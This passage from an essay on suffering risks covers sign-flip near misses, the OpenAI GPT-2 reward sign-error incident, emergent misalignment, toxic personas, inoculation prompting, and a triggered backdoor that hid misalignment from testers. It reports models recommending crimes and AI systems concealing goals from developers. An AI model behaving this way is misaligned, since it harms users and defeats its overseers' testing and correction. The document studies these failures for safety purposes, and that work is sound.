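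Let *p* be the probability of a flip, and measure suffering as a share of the maximum. With the concern for suffering, expected suffering is at best *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*. Without it, expected suffering is 0.000001. Specifying the concern therefore increases expected suffering whenever *p* is greater than one in a million. If *p* were one in 100,000, the AI would eliminate suffering in 99,999 of 100,000 cases, but expected suffering would still be ten times higher than without the concern.

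The result arises because the future contains far less suffering by default than the maximum possible. Someone who wanted to maximise paperclips would not have this problem, because most futures contain hardly any paperclips. An AI that minimised them by mistake would destroy very few, and one that worked would create astronomical numbers.

The calculation assumes that the flipped AI gains control of everything within reach and pursues its reversed goal with perfect efficiency. It also uses a default share of one millionth, which Tomasik offers only as an illustration. The default is an average over all futures, so it already includes any chance of extortion or of a sadistic ruler. If those risks raised it to one part in 10,000, the flip would have to be 100 times as likely before it mattered. But if an AI that worked as intended removed only half of the default suffering, a flip half as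 likely would be enough.

The AI's other values also matter. Ordinary human values already condemn torture, so an AI with a full copy of them would create torment after a sign flip even without an added special concern for suffering. The calculation is therefore mainly an argument against giving an AI any detailed idea of what people consider worse than death, and a much weaker one against making an AI with human values care somewhat more about suffering.

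Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and has no settled view on whether concern for suffering is harmful overall. He suspects that such concern is quite positive among people who can research these questions, and that wider concern in society produces more such researchers. He is less sure about explicitly specifying that concern in an AI. His caution seems right, because nobody can estimate the probability of a sign flip to within a factor of a thousand, and the conclusion depends on whether that probability is above or below one in a million.

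### Near-miss risk and the amount of alignment work

A near miss would be almost impossible if nobody did any alignment research, because AI systems would pursue goals unrelated to human values, and it would be impossible if alignment research succeeded perfectly. The risk must therefore rise and then fall as alignment effort increases. Tomasik compares this to the Laffer curve in economics, on which a tax raises no revenue at a rate of 0% or 100% and raises the most somewhere in between.

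More alignment work reduces near-miss risk only if the world is past the point where that risk peaks, and nobody knows where that point is. DiGiovanni lists near misses among his reasons for doubting that alignment work reliably reduces s-risks. Tomasik stresses that his curve shows only near-miss risk, while alignment also affects other pathways to astronomical suffering and has great benefits according to many value systems.

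The curve also represents alignment research as a single quantity, although some of it could target near misses directly. Gloor recommends solving the problems with the worst failure modes first, so that later progress is unlikely to end in a near miss. He suggests asking, for example, whether an AI is more likely to go badly wrong with explicitly written goals or with a procedure for working out what people would want. Tomasik likewise thinks research on avoiding near misses would probably achieve more than raising or lowering the total amount of alignment research.

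### Keeping AI designs away from the worst outcomes

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls an outcome hyperexistential if it is worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. As a safeguard, he proposes that an AI's design should be far from any design that would cause such an outcome, so that no simple error could turn one into the other. An AI that maximises V, a function representing human values, breaks this rule because a single sign error would make it minimise V. It would also know exactly which outcome is worst by human standards, and an extortionist could threaten to bring that outcome about.

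Yudkowsky first considers a decoy. The designers could add a term W to the AI's goals V that makes writing a particular meaningless string of characters on paper the worst possible event. If the sign of V + W flipped, the AI would cover the universe with such pieces of paper, which would be no worse than covering it with paperclips. Extortionists, too, would threaten to produce the paper, much as they would threaten to make Baumann's platinum sphere.

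The decoy fails because the AI could work out that nobody would ever write that string if its own goals didn't mention it. The easiest way to prevent the string from being written would be to leave W out of its successor's goals, leaving the successor with only V. To avoid this, the designers could pick an event that people don't care about but that would happen at least once anyway, since dropping W wouldn't prevent it. They would also have to balance W carefully against V, so that the AI didn't neglect V to prevent a trivial event.

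Yudkowsky prefers not to give early AI systems a complete account of human values. An AI built for limited tasks could avoid side effects in general, except those its operators had approved, without knowing which would be worst. If people trained it on labelled examples, they could give death and every fate worse than death the same label. If its goals were then flipped, it might still kill everyone, but it would have no description of a worse outcome to aim for.

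The principle wouldn't work for ordinary existential risks, because any AI powerful enough to save the world is also close to one that could destroy it. In Yudkowsky's comparison, a calculator that correctly adds 17 and 17 is always close to one that gives −34, and engineers simply try to prevent the error. Far fewer designs would lead to fates worse than death, so designers may be able to stay well away from them. To do so, they would have to avoid trying to teach an early AI everything people value, which many alignment proposals aim to do.

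This advice is hard to follow with language models because they are trained on huge amounts of human writing, including detailed accounts of torture and hell. A model that can describe such things doesn't necessarily have them as goals, but its developers can't keep the information out as easily as the designers Yudkowsky imagined could.

Gloor suggests a different safeguard, in which a simple, unambitious backup goal takes over if the main goal fails certain safety tests. The developers would have to agree on tests that reliably detect a faulty goal. A sign error might be easy to test for, but a subtly wrong idea of happiness might pass every test they thought of.

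### A sign error at OpenAI

A sign error has already reversed the goal of a real AI system, though with trivial consequences. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes the incident, which happened at OpenAI. Researchers there wanted a version of the language model GPT-2 to continue stories in a positive and happy way. People read a passage with four possible continuations and chose the best. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, which scored any continuation by how much people would probably like it, and then trained the language model to earn high scores.

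A model that only chases a score tends to end up writing nonsense that happens to score well. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty that grew as the model moved away from its original way of writing. For a passage *x* and a continuation *y*, the training signal was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here *r* is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the model in training gives to the continuation, ρ is the probability that the original model gives to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

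While reorganising the code, someone introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model pursued the lowest-rated content while still writing natural English. The human raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage was.

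Ziegler and colleagues were asleep while the model trained, and noticed the problem only when training had finished. They suggest letting any rater stop training, as workers at Toyota can stop a production line by pulling a cord.

The incident fits Yudkowsky's worry closely. By telling the raters what to mark down most heavily, the researchers had also specified what the model would produce if the sign was wrong. It fits SignFlip less well, because the model could only write short passages and nobody could have mistaken its output for success. The bug survived because nobody was checking the samples, any one of which would have shown engineers that something was wrong.

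### Emergent misalignment

Language models can also become malicious after training that seems to have little to do with malice. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A model with emergent misalignment may still refuse harmful requests, unlike a jailbroken model, which a user has tricked into answering them. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) makes this distinction and cites work that also found the effect in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma model families.

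Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced and extended the result at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and generated a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then asked the copies 44 test questions. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

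Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, and none of the sets of correct answers did. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model that had learned to give bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones, which is worrying because people reviewing the data are less likely to notice them. Rewarding a reasoning model for inaccurate answers, without showing it any examples, also produced the effect.

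Misalignment rates vary with the model and the training data. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time. In their own experiments mixing correct and incorrect data, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but for code it appeared only when 75% was wrong.

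To find the cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They ranked about 2.1 million features by how much more active they became after fine-tuning on wrong answers, and took the top 1,000. They then strengthened each one in the original model to see whether it caused misaligned answers, and kept the ten with the strongest effect.

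The most powerful of the ten was the "toxic persona". In ordinary text it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Several of the other nine were related to sarcasm.

A persona is a stable character that a language model takes on, shaping its behaviour across tasks. Wang and colleagues think a model learns many personas from the text it reads before fine-tuning, including cruel and dishonest ones. A dishonest character is more likely than an honest one to give bad advice, so training on bad advice strengthens dishonest characters. These characters also do many other harmful things, so the model starts doing them too. Some of the reasoning models mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

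A later paper by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), partly supports this account. It reports that misalignment is broad but uneven, and that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning helps predict how misaligned its answer will be afterwards, as we would expect if fine-tuning strengthened something the model had already learned. But emergent misalignment doesn't always require training on wrong answers. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reports that training models to express unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, also produced it, while training on popular tastes did not. Nothing in the unusual answers is cruel, so the link between a narrow habit and a malicious character can be very indirect.

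### Inoculation prompting and its limits

Emergent misalignment was easy to reverse in some tests. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned from insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 120 examples, its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Using the same amount of correct health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5%.

Tan and colleagues, most of whom list the Center on Long-Term Risk as an affiliation, tried to prevent the problem instead. Their method, inoculation prompting, adds to the training data an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then omits it when people use the model. To test it, they trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written all in capital letters. When the training data included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

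They then trained models on insecure code, cheating at tasks and unpopular tastes, each time with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". These models became much less misaligned than models trained without the instruction, though they still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. An instruction that described an ordinary coding assistant didn't help, so the content of the instruction matters.

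Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the bad answers less surprising to the model. Training changes a model until the answers in its data become likely. Suppose a model would write insecure code 1% of the time without an instruction and 60% of the time when told to be evil. With the instruction in place, training has much less to change, so it puts less pressure on the model's general character.

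The remedy is incomplete. Tan and colleagues themselves found that telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested models that had come to identify as Hitler after fine-tuning. Without inoculation, 11% of their answers were misaligned. One inoculation prompt reduced this to 6%, and another to 2%. But with the 2% prompt, the rate rose to 13% under some test prompts, and the models identified as Hitler 90% of the time when given the training instruction again. With the 6% prompt, even the harmless-looking instruction "Adopt a HHH LLM character", which asks the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, significantly increased misalignment.

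*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the suppressed behaviour returns most strongly when a prompt puts the model in an internal state similar to the one in which it trained. It also reports that mixing harmless data into training, or fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards, can leave the same kind of hidden misalignment. The quick recovery that Wang and colleagues observed is therefore less reassuring, because their test questions might have missed any misalignment that remained.

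Other attempts have had mixed results. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moved inoculation to an earlier stage of training. This reduced the misalignment caused by later training on risky advice from 49% to 21% on questions similar to the training data, and from 41% to 17% on others. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better on the similar questions and about as well on the others. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) studied models that learned to cheat for reward during reinforcement learning. Inoculation prompts kept their misalignment close to that of models that never cheated. Training a model on documents claiming that such cheating is compatible with good behaviour didn't protect it, even though the model professed this belief and defended it in debate.

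### Whether a malicious persona is a near miss

Malicious personas can reasonably be classed as near misses. The developers want a helpful assistant and mostly succeed, but a small flaw in the data produces one that seems to have the opposite character. Training on a few hundred examples can undo the change. The toxic persona also works a little like a plus or minus sign, since pushing the model's internal activity in one direction makes the model malicious and pushing it in the other suppresses the malice.

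However, a near miss in Tomasik's sense happens because someone tried to instil good values. Wang and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. The malicious character therefore seems to come from human writing rather than from a nearly successful attempt at alignment. When they used reinforcement learning instead, the versions without safety training became more misaligned than those with it, which suggests that alignment work can protect against the problem.

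A malicious persona doesn't minimise human values either. The toxic persona made GPT-4o sound like a comically evil character and recommend crimes, but it didn't make the model's factual answers less accurate. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention wanting control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. These models imitate villains, and human villains usually want money, power or revenge rather than as much suffering as possible.

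If such a persona took hold in a powerful AI, the result would probably look more like rule by a malevolent person than like SignFlip. It would also differ from MisconfiguredMinds because the harm would be deliberate. For practical purposes, the persona route still belongs with alignment failures, because only the people who choose the training data can prevent it, and screening political candidates for cruelty wouldn't help.

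### Whether developers would notice

The OpenAI bug produced output so bad that anyone who glanced at it would have noticed. Most sign errors would probably be even easier to catch, because they would make a system incoherent or useless. An AI that tried to do the opposite of what its developers wanted would fail its first tests unless it was capable enough to hide its goals. Developers of a very powerful AI would also have strong reasons to test it before giving it control of anything.

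Present systems also have no explicit utility function whose sign could flip. Any aims a language model has are spread across its billions of numerical weights. In Ziegler and colleagues' work, the reward model was a separate program that scored the language model's output during training. An error in the reward model would change the language model gradually, and the developers could watch it happen. If training stopped before release, a later error in the reward model would have no effect.

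A sign error could still matter in systems that keep learning after release, when developers may pay less attention. It could also enter through newer safety methods. Wang and colleagues made models less malicious by subtracting a multiple of the toxic persona feature from their internal activity. If an engineer got the sign wrong, this safeguard would add the feature and make the model more malicious. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* shows that this kind of intervention can cause broad misalignment on its own.

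Tests can miss subtler problems. Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 pieces of insecure code with a secret trigger in the request and 6,000 pieces of secure code without the trigger. The model gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know about it would have found nothing wrong. Looking inside the model may help. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model still passed all their behavioural tests.

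Misconfigured minds would be the hardest failure to detect. Developers would have to recognise that the minds an AI was creating were miserable, and researchers can't yet tell whether any digital mind feels anything. If the AI also designed how those minds described themselves, the minds might all report being happy.

People have already made mistakes of this subtler kind. Tomasik cites an old Buddhist practice of freeing captive animals out of compassion, which has become a business in some places. Organisations order birds in bulk to release them, and hunters wait nearby to catch them again. If people hadn't cared about animals, nobody would have caught those birds for release. The harm is visible, but it persists because the practice still looks kind to the people who pay for it.

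### What determines likelihood and severity

Four conditions would have to hold for a near miss on an astronomical scale: an AI is powerful enough to shape the long-term future, it has a detailed idea of what people value, an error turns that idea towards suffering, and nobody can correct the error in time. If each condition had a 10% chance, given the ones before it, the combined probability would be one in 10,000, or 100 times the threshold in Tomasik's calculation. If each had a 1% chance, the combined probability would be one in 100 million, or a hundredth of the threshold. Nobody has evidence favouring one set of guesses over the other.

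The condition about the error is the most specific to this pathway. The error that SignFlip requires seems very unlikely, because few possible errors would reverse an AI's goals and leave its abilities intact. MisconfiguredMinds requires a much more ordinary error, but someone must also ask the AI to create vast numbers of minds. The evidence is strongest for malicious personas, since researchers can produce them at will, but no experiment has shown one that lasted through long training or pursued a plan of its own.

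The severity depends mainly on whether the AI wants the suffering itself. A coercer might use a ten-thousandth of its resources for a punishment, because it wants the rest for something else. An AI in SignFlip would have no other use for its resources, so it would use all of them to produce the most intense suffering it could. No other pathway has a comparable worst case, except perhaps a ruler who wanted as much suffering as possible.

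Some protections take little effort. Developers can test the sign of a training signal in minutes, let anyone involved halt a training run, and check the data for wrong answers. These measures would do little against MisconfiguredMinds. The best protection in that case may be for people to keep the power to stop the AI and change its instructions after it has begun creating minds, because they may learn only then how to tell whether those minds are suffering.

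## How the pathways affect one another

The causes of astronomical suffering overlap and can lead to one another, so measures against one often affect the others. For example, if people can change an AI's instructions after its release, they have some protection against a near miss, but a cruel ruler with the same power could order the AI to torment his enemies.

### How one cause leads to another

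War can create the motives for deliberate cruelty. People who lose relatives in a war often come to believe that the enemy deserves to suffer. DiGiovanni notes that hostility towards an outgroup could strengthen the wish for retribution. A government that began torturing prisoners to win a war might continue after winning, because its supporters now wanted revenge.

Malevolent leaders also make war more likely. In the earlier dispute over a territory worth 100, an ordinary leader of country A would accept any share above 40, but a spiteful one would reject anything below about 53. Country B could avoid war with either by offering 54, but it may not know which kind it faces. If B thinks there is a 20% chance that the leader is spiteful, offering 41 leaves it with about 51 on average, while offering 54 leaves it with 46. B therefore offers 41, and if the leader is spiteful, he goes to war.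 B would offer 54 only if it thought the chance that he was spiteful was greater than one in three.

Others can also coerce an AI that cares about suffering by threatening to cause it. An AI with humane values is therefore at risk if it shares the world with one that has none. The same is true of an AI that has nearly acquired good values, as long as it cares about minds.

Rivalry can cause harm even without war. DiGiovanni points out that developers racing to build the first general AI have a reason to neglect precautions that prevent rare disasters but don't improve ordinary performance. Checking for near misses is one such precaution. A race could also rule out digital workers that feel no pain if they cost slightly more than ones that do.

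### Baumann's risk factors

Because the causes are so entangled, Baumann looked for conditions that make many kinds of s-risk more likely or more severe. He calls them risk factors, a term from disaster prevention. A weak government doesn't cause an earthquake, for example, but it may respond badly and so increase the damage. He describes four risk factors in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks*.

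*Advanced technological capabilities* contribute to all four pathways. Space settlement could multiply the number of sentient beings, and detailed simulations could create minds that suffer. Baumann thinks the order in which technologies arrive matters less for s-risks than for extinction, because a mature civilisation would eventually have every possible technology. That seems doubtful for conflict, where an early binding threat could lock in a disaster before safer technology arrived.

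*Weak efforts at prevention* can result from ignorance of the risks, competitive pressure or indifference. They mainly contribute to incidental suffering and near misses, but they also matter for conflict because developers would have to install safeguards such as surrogate goals before anyone made a threat. Baumann is unsure whether indifference increases agential s-risks, since greater compassion might increase them instead.

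*Poor security and law enforcement* contributes to both malevolence and coercion. States already ban extortion, and Baumann (2021), in *How can we reduce s-risks?*, suggests researching how such laws could still apply to nations, companies and AI systems in very different circumstances. Strong defences are not enough, because if powers in distant galaxies couldn't attack one another, nobody could stop a ruler from tormenting the beings in his own territory. Baumann thinks strong defences may be a bigger concern for s-risks than strong offensive weapons.

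*Polarisation and divergence of values* make conflict more likely and increase the chance that some powerful group wants to hurt others. They also prevent bargains that could reduce incidental suffering. Suppose painless digital workers cost 0.5% more than ones that suffer, and a group that controls 2% of the economy cares whether they suffer. Paying the extra cost for everyone else would take about 0.49% of the economy, or a quarter of the group's share. The group could end the suffering without persuading anyone to care, provided the others were willing to bargain with it. Its willingness to pay would also give the others a reason to pretend that they planned to use suffering workers, which would turn a trade into extortion.

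Baumann guesses that a world with all four factors would be more than four times as bad as a world with one, because success in one area can compensate for failure in another. For example, a society that enforced a basic rule against deliberate harm might prevent the worst outcomes even if few people cared about suffering. If each factor doubled expected suffering, removing one factor from the worst world would reduce suffering from 16 units to 8, while removing the only factor from a safer world would reduce it from 2 units to 1.

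Reducing one factor can make a different danger worse. Police who could stop every rogue actor would need extensive surveillance, which would also help a dictator. Baumann would like future capabilities to be spread so that no single actor could cause an s-risk, but he admits it's hard to see how.

### Alignment research

An AI with goals unrelated to human values would probably try to use everything within reach for those goals. DiGiovanni argues that it might run many suffering computations while making and carrying out its plans, and might be especially willing to start conflicts. Successful alignment would reduce both dangers and give people more time to decide how to settle space without causing great suffering.

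The benefit of aligning AI with people depends on what people value, which is why *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* warns about locking in today's values. DiGiovanni adds that an AI aligned with people might be especially inclined to spread sentient life, but might not prevent serious suffering in it. Suppose an indifferent AI puts 0.01% of its resources into suffering minds, while an aligned AI puts half of its resources into creating people and animals, 1% of whom are miserable. The aligned AI would put 50 times as much into suffering minds, though it would also create a great deal of happiness.

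Alignment research can increase near-miss risk, depending on how far alignment has progressed. It could also give a malevolent ruler an AI that does what he wants. Developers could train the AI to refuse to torture anyone, but it would then need a concept of torture, and an error might make torture its goal. Yudkowsky's proposal to give death and every worse fate the same label might help, since the AI could refuse them all without knowing which was worst.

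Unaligned rivals could also threaten an aligned AI. For several of these reasons, DiGiovanni doubts that alignment work reliably reduces s-risks.

### Widening moral concern

Campaigners could try to persuade people to care about all sentient beings, including animals and digital minds. Researchers call this moral circle expansion. It targets incidental suffering most directly, because people who care about digital workers will give up more to spare them suffering. DiGiovanni expects it to reduce natural s-risks and some agential ones.

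But people who care about a being don't always want what would reduce its suffering. Magnus Vinding's *Moral Circle Expansion Might Increase Future Suffering* quotes Tomasik's observation that most people who care about wild animals want to preserve their habitats, although wild animals suffer greatly there. People who valued digital minds might similarly want to create more of them. If wider concern reduced the share of digital minds suffering, from 10% to 5%, but led people to create three times as many digital minds in total, the number suffering would rise by half.

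Tomasik gives a different example on his website Reducing Suffering. Anthony spreads compassion for animals because he wants people to protect them and their environment. He persuades Briana, but she concludes that the best way to reduce animals' misery is to reduce the wilderness they live in. She then campaigns for that. By Anthony's values, he would have done better not to persuade her. Someone who cared only about reducing suffering might be pleased with the result, so whether it counts as a failure depends on whose values we use.

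Wider moral concern could also make a near miss worse. If people valued only biological minds, an AI with a mistaken idea of happiness could create only as many miserable biological creatures as space could hold. If campaigners had persuaded people to value software minds equally, the AI might create many more miserable minds with the same resources.

The effect on conflict is also mixed. People who value more kinds of beings have more reason to compromise on those beings' behalf, but coercers also have more beings to threaten. Baumann warns that controversial campaigns could cause a lasting backlash, and that severe conflict involving altruistic movements could lead to s-risks.

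He suggests promoting suffering-focused ethics alongside moral circle expansion to counter some of these effects. People who want less suffering, not just more beings to care about, would have less reason to fill space with new minds. DiGiovanni also warns that opponents might respond by promoting other values, so the two campaigns cancel out, and that some converts might take drastic action based on a poor understanding of its consequences. Arguing against retribution, which DiGiovanni mentions too, seems to have fewer drawbacks. It would weaken one of the main motives for cruelty without giving anyone a reason to create more minds or giving coercers a new target.

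### Cooperation between AI systems

Research on cooperation aims to stop AI systems from fighting or carrying out threats, for example through safe Pareto improvements, which make failed bargaining less destructive. DiGiovanni considers this research arguably a more robust way to reduce s-risks than alignment work.

Some work that reduces one of these risks could also reduce others. If AI companies coordinated, they could avoid training systems with incompatible standards for bargaining, and a slower race would leave more time to look for near misses. More compromise between governments could help digital workers and animals, because even a minority that cared about them could obtain concessions.

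DiGiovanni also mentions research on agents that make decisions in similar ways. Such an agent might reason that if it accommodates the others' values, they will probably accommodate its own. It would then have a reason to avoid causing suffering the others cared about, even if it was itself indifferent to suffering.

Cooperation does little for beings that have no part in the bargain and nobody to represent them. If two indifferent AIs replaced a war with a treaty, they would avoid the losses of fighting, but their workers might suffer as much as before. A treaty that guaranteed every power's borders could also protect a cruel ruler because, like Baumann's strong defences, it would prevent outsiders from stopping what the ruler did at home.

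Partial success could worsen even the conflict pathway. In the earlier example, coercers carried out the most punishments when threats had only just become worthwhile, so tools that make commitments somewhat more believable could increase suffering if they spread before safe Pareto improvements do.

### Keeping malevolent people from power

Safeguards against malevolent people would probably reduce conflict too, since fewer leaders would prefer a costly war to a reasonable settlement. AI companies could help by protecting their systems against hackers and by dividing authority so that nobody inside had unchecked control. Baumann also favours reducing political polarisation through measures such as voting reform, public service broadcasting and citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public discuss policy together.

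These measures would have little effect on incidental suffering, which people can cause without any cruelty. Screening could reduce near-miss risk slightly if it covered the people whose judgements train AI systems, but well-meaning people can also make sign errors.

Buhler raises the possibility that reducing sadism could increase s-risks overall. He divides the causes of s-risks into two broad groups: the number of agents who keep control over the long-term future, and the power of the harmful ones among them. Sadism might go together with traits that reduce the number of agents who keep control. If so, making sadists less powerful would leave more agents in control, and so more room for conflict between them.

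Suppose a sadistic leader has a 30% chance of starting a war that ends civilisation, and a kinder replacement has a 10% chance. With the replacement, civilisation survives 90% of the time instead of 70%, so there are more futures in which an s-risk could happen. The replacement still reduces s-risks overall if the risk in each surviving future falls by more than about 22%. That is a fairly modest requirement, since a sadist in control of a surviving civilisation would be one of its main dangers. Buhler doesn't show that sadism reduces the number of agents in this way, and he notes that he wrote the argument in 2024 and may no longer hold every view in it. He also worries about harmful side effects that nobody has thought of, which no calculation can include.

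Dividing power creates a more definite trade-off between cruelty and conflict. A single ruler has no rival power to fight, but might be malevolent and face no opposition. Ten independent powers make 45 pairs, any of which might come into conflict. Sharing power within one government may be safer than dividing the world among separate armed powers, because it makes cruelty harder without creating more armies that could fight each other.

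### The effects side by side

An asterisk marks the effects supported only by argument, which is nearly all of them. The rest have some historical or experimental support, though only at scales far smaller than astronomical.

| Pathway | Alignment research | Wider moral concern | Cooperation between AI systems | Keeping malevolent people from power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict and threats | Fewer wars started by unaligned AI, but humane AI is easier to threaten* | More reason to compromise, but more to threaten and a risk of backlash* | Lower if it works, but possibly higher at first | Fewer spiteful leaders, but perhaps more surviving rivals* |
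| Side effects of other goals | Lower if people care about the minds that AI creates, otherwise possibly higher* | Lower per mind, but people may create more minds | Lower if races slow and minorities can bargain* | Little change* |
| Deliberate cruelty | Higher if cruel people control the AI* | Less hatred of outgroups, but little effect on sadism* | Little change, or higher if treaties protect cruel rulers* | Lower |
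| Near misses | Rises at first, then falls | Higher, because an error affects more kinds of minds* | Lower if developers have more time for testing* | Slightly lower if screening covers the people who train AI* |

The evidence for the unmarked effects is uneven. Societies have abolished slavery, which suggests that wider concern can end an institution that causes great suffering, though economic and political changes also played a part. The low share of mass killing under democracies gives some support to limiting malevolent leaders. On cooperation, Oesterheld and colleagues have tested only an early step, in which a language model treats a harmless threat like a harmful one. For near misses, experiments show that small errors in training can produce malicious behaviour and that safety training sometimes reduces it, but not where the risk peaks.

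Each kind of prevention could make at least one pathway worse, but some can offset each other's side effects. Surrogate goals would make it safer to build an AI that cares about suffering, because threats against it would do less harm. Keeping cruel people from power would make it safer to build an AI that obeys its controller. The order can therefore matter, since building obedient AI before there are limits on its controllers would increase the danger from malevolence.

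### Whether alignment work reduces s-risks overall

In *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks*, part of an online debate, MichaelStJules (2021) argued that AI safety work could increase s-risks by preventing extinction. If an AI with no interest in minds killed everyone, nobody would be left to create suffering minds, and there might be no one to threaten. This is not a reason to want extinction, and someone who values happiness or the lives of existing people has strong reasons to prevent it. But preventing extinction does not automatically prevent astronomical suffering.

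Steven Byrnes, who declared a conflict of interest, replied that obvious techniques would already give an AI goals at least vaguely related to what its developers want, rather than random ones. He thinks further research would then mostly turn these into the right goals, which would reduce s-risks. He warned that this depends on the kind of AI, since a system that developed its own hidden goals during training and deceived its developers might well end up with random goals.

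MichaelStJules doubted that a clear boundary separates random goals from vaguely right ones. If moving an AI closer to human values increases s-risks at first, by making it more interested in sentience and more open to threats, further movement might keep increasing them for much of the remaining distance. Suppose expected suffering is 1 unit with a random goal, 10 units with a vaguely right goal and half a unit with the right one. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from random to vaguely right adds 0.9 units, while moving the same probability from vaguely right to right removes 0.95 units. With these numbers, both could be correct about the work they had in mind, and the overall effect would depend on how much of each kind of work was done.

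Byrnes also distinguished AI safety from trying to give an AI human values in full. Safety researchers might decide that this is too dangerous and recommend AI limited to particular tasks instead. MichaelStJules replied that the two are hard to separate in practice, because research on how machines can learn human values may help someone build a risky system even if most safety researchers advise against it.

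They also disagreed about how much planning helps when nobody can check the results. Byrnes compared two teams with an hour to prepare for an unfamiliar board game. One studies the rulebook and the other throws it away and watches television. He would bet on the first team, even though some of its ideas may be wrong. MichaelStJules accepted that it was useful to know about sign errors, but said that learning about them had mostly made it harder to tell which interventions help. A board game also has a fixed rulebook and a clear winner, while s-risk researchers have to guess at both the rules and the effects of their moves.

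Byrnes conceded that an AI with a full set of human values would face sign errors and threats from rival AIs, two dangers that other AIs might not face. He proposed sorting individual research projects into those that would help on some plausible views and do harm on none, such as an analysis of what happens when a stray particle changes one bit in a computer's memory, and those that would help on some views but do harm on others. By the end, the dispute was largely about how much research belongs in each group, with Byrnes putting most technical work in the first.

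Experience with language models since 2021 supports part of his case. Developers train these models on human writing and instructions, and the malicious personas that have emerged from faulty training resemble human villains much more than paperclip maximizers. If more powerful systems are similar, their goals are unlikely to be random, so stopping alignment research wouldn't lead to the relatively harmless failure that the objection relies on. AI companies would keep trying to make their products behave as intended even if everyone worried about s-risks stopped helping.

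This favours work that makes existing alignment efforts less error-prone over slowing alignment research in general. The danger from malevolent controllers remains, and it increases as AI becomes more obedient. A system that learned mainly by competing with other AIs might also have goals much less like ours. Another participant in the debate warned that people who have spent years on AI safety, themselves included, are probably biased towards thinking that it does good. This is a reason to test Byrnes's optimism carefully, especially about research on teaching machines the whole of human values.

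## How researchers rank the pathways

Some people who want to reduce s-risks have published their views on which causes are the largest, though most of these views are brief and cautious. The most explicit come from the Center on Long-Term Risk, called the Foundational Research Institute until 2020. Its researchers put conflict first for several years and have since moved much of their work to malicious AI.

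### The Center on Long-Term Risk's case for conflict

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) is a research agenda on preventing conflict between advanced AI systems. In the preface, which he posted in December 2019, Clifton wrote that s-risks might arise from malevolence, accident or conflict. The Center believed s-risks from conflict were among the most important, tractable and neglected. Clifton was most concerned about threats against altruistic values by powerful AI systems or by people using AI, and he thought these threats might be among the largest sources of expected suffering.

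His reasons were that threats have endangered civilisation before, as in the Cold War, and that advanced AI could greatly increase the harm that a threat involves. He gave no estimate for malevolence or accidents for comparison. He said that work against hatred and sadism and work to promote concern for digital minds were important, but he left both out of the agenda and said the Center on Long-Term Risk was supporting them separately. The Center's *Our plans for 2020* quoted the preface to explain why its staff would follow the agenda that year.

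When a reader asked Clifton whether a focus on s-risks led to different technical goals, he replied that it changed which problems in AI safety seemed most pressing. He gave near misses as a danger that people worried about s-risks might notice more, and added that some of his colleagues had more developed views on them than he did. He had also tried to choose research that would be valuable to people who gave s-risks no special weight, so his agenda is weaker evidence about which risk is largest than one chosen for the size of the risk alone.

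In its broadest claim about the size of s-risks, the Center on Long-Term Risk stated in March 2021 that several agential s-risks were "among the largest s-risks in expectation". The claim appears in an overview of its research on how AI systems interact.

This claim ranks the four causes only loosely. Agential s-risks include threats, sadism and, in DiGiovanni's classification, near misses, so three of the four causes fall at least partly within the class. Someone who accepts the claim could still think that malevolence is a bigger danger than conflict, or that one incidental s-risk is as large as any agential one.

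In the same overview, Clifton considered conflict important to work on because he thought that conflict, and preferences that lead to it, were among the most plausible causes of astronomical suffering. People who don't prioritise suffering would also have reasons to prevent conflict, since it could cause extinction or waste resources that civilisation needs to flourish, but he thought the case was clearer for those who do.

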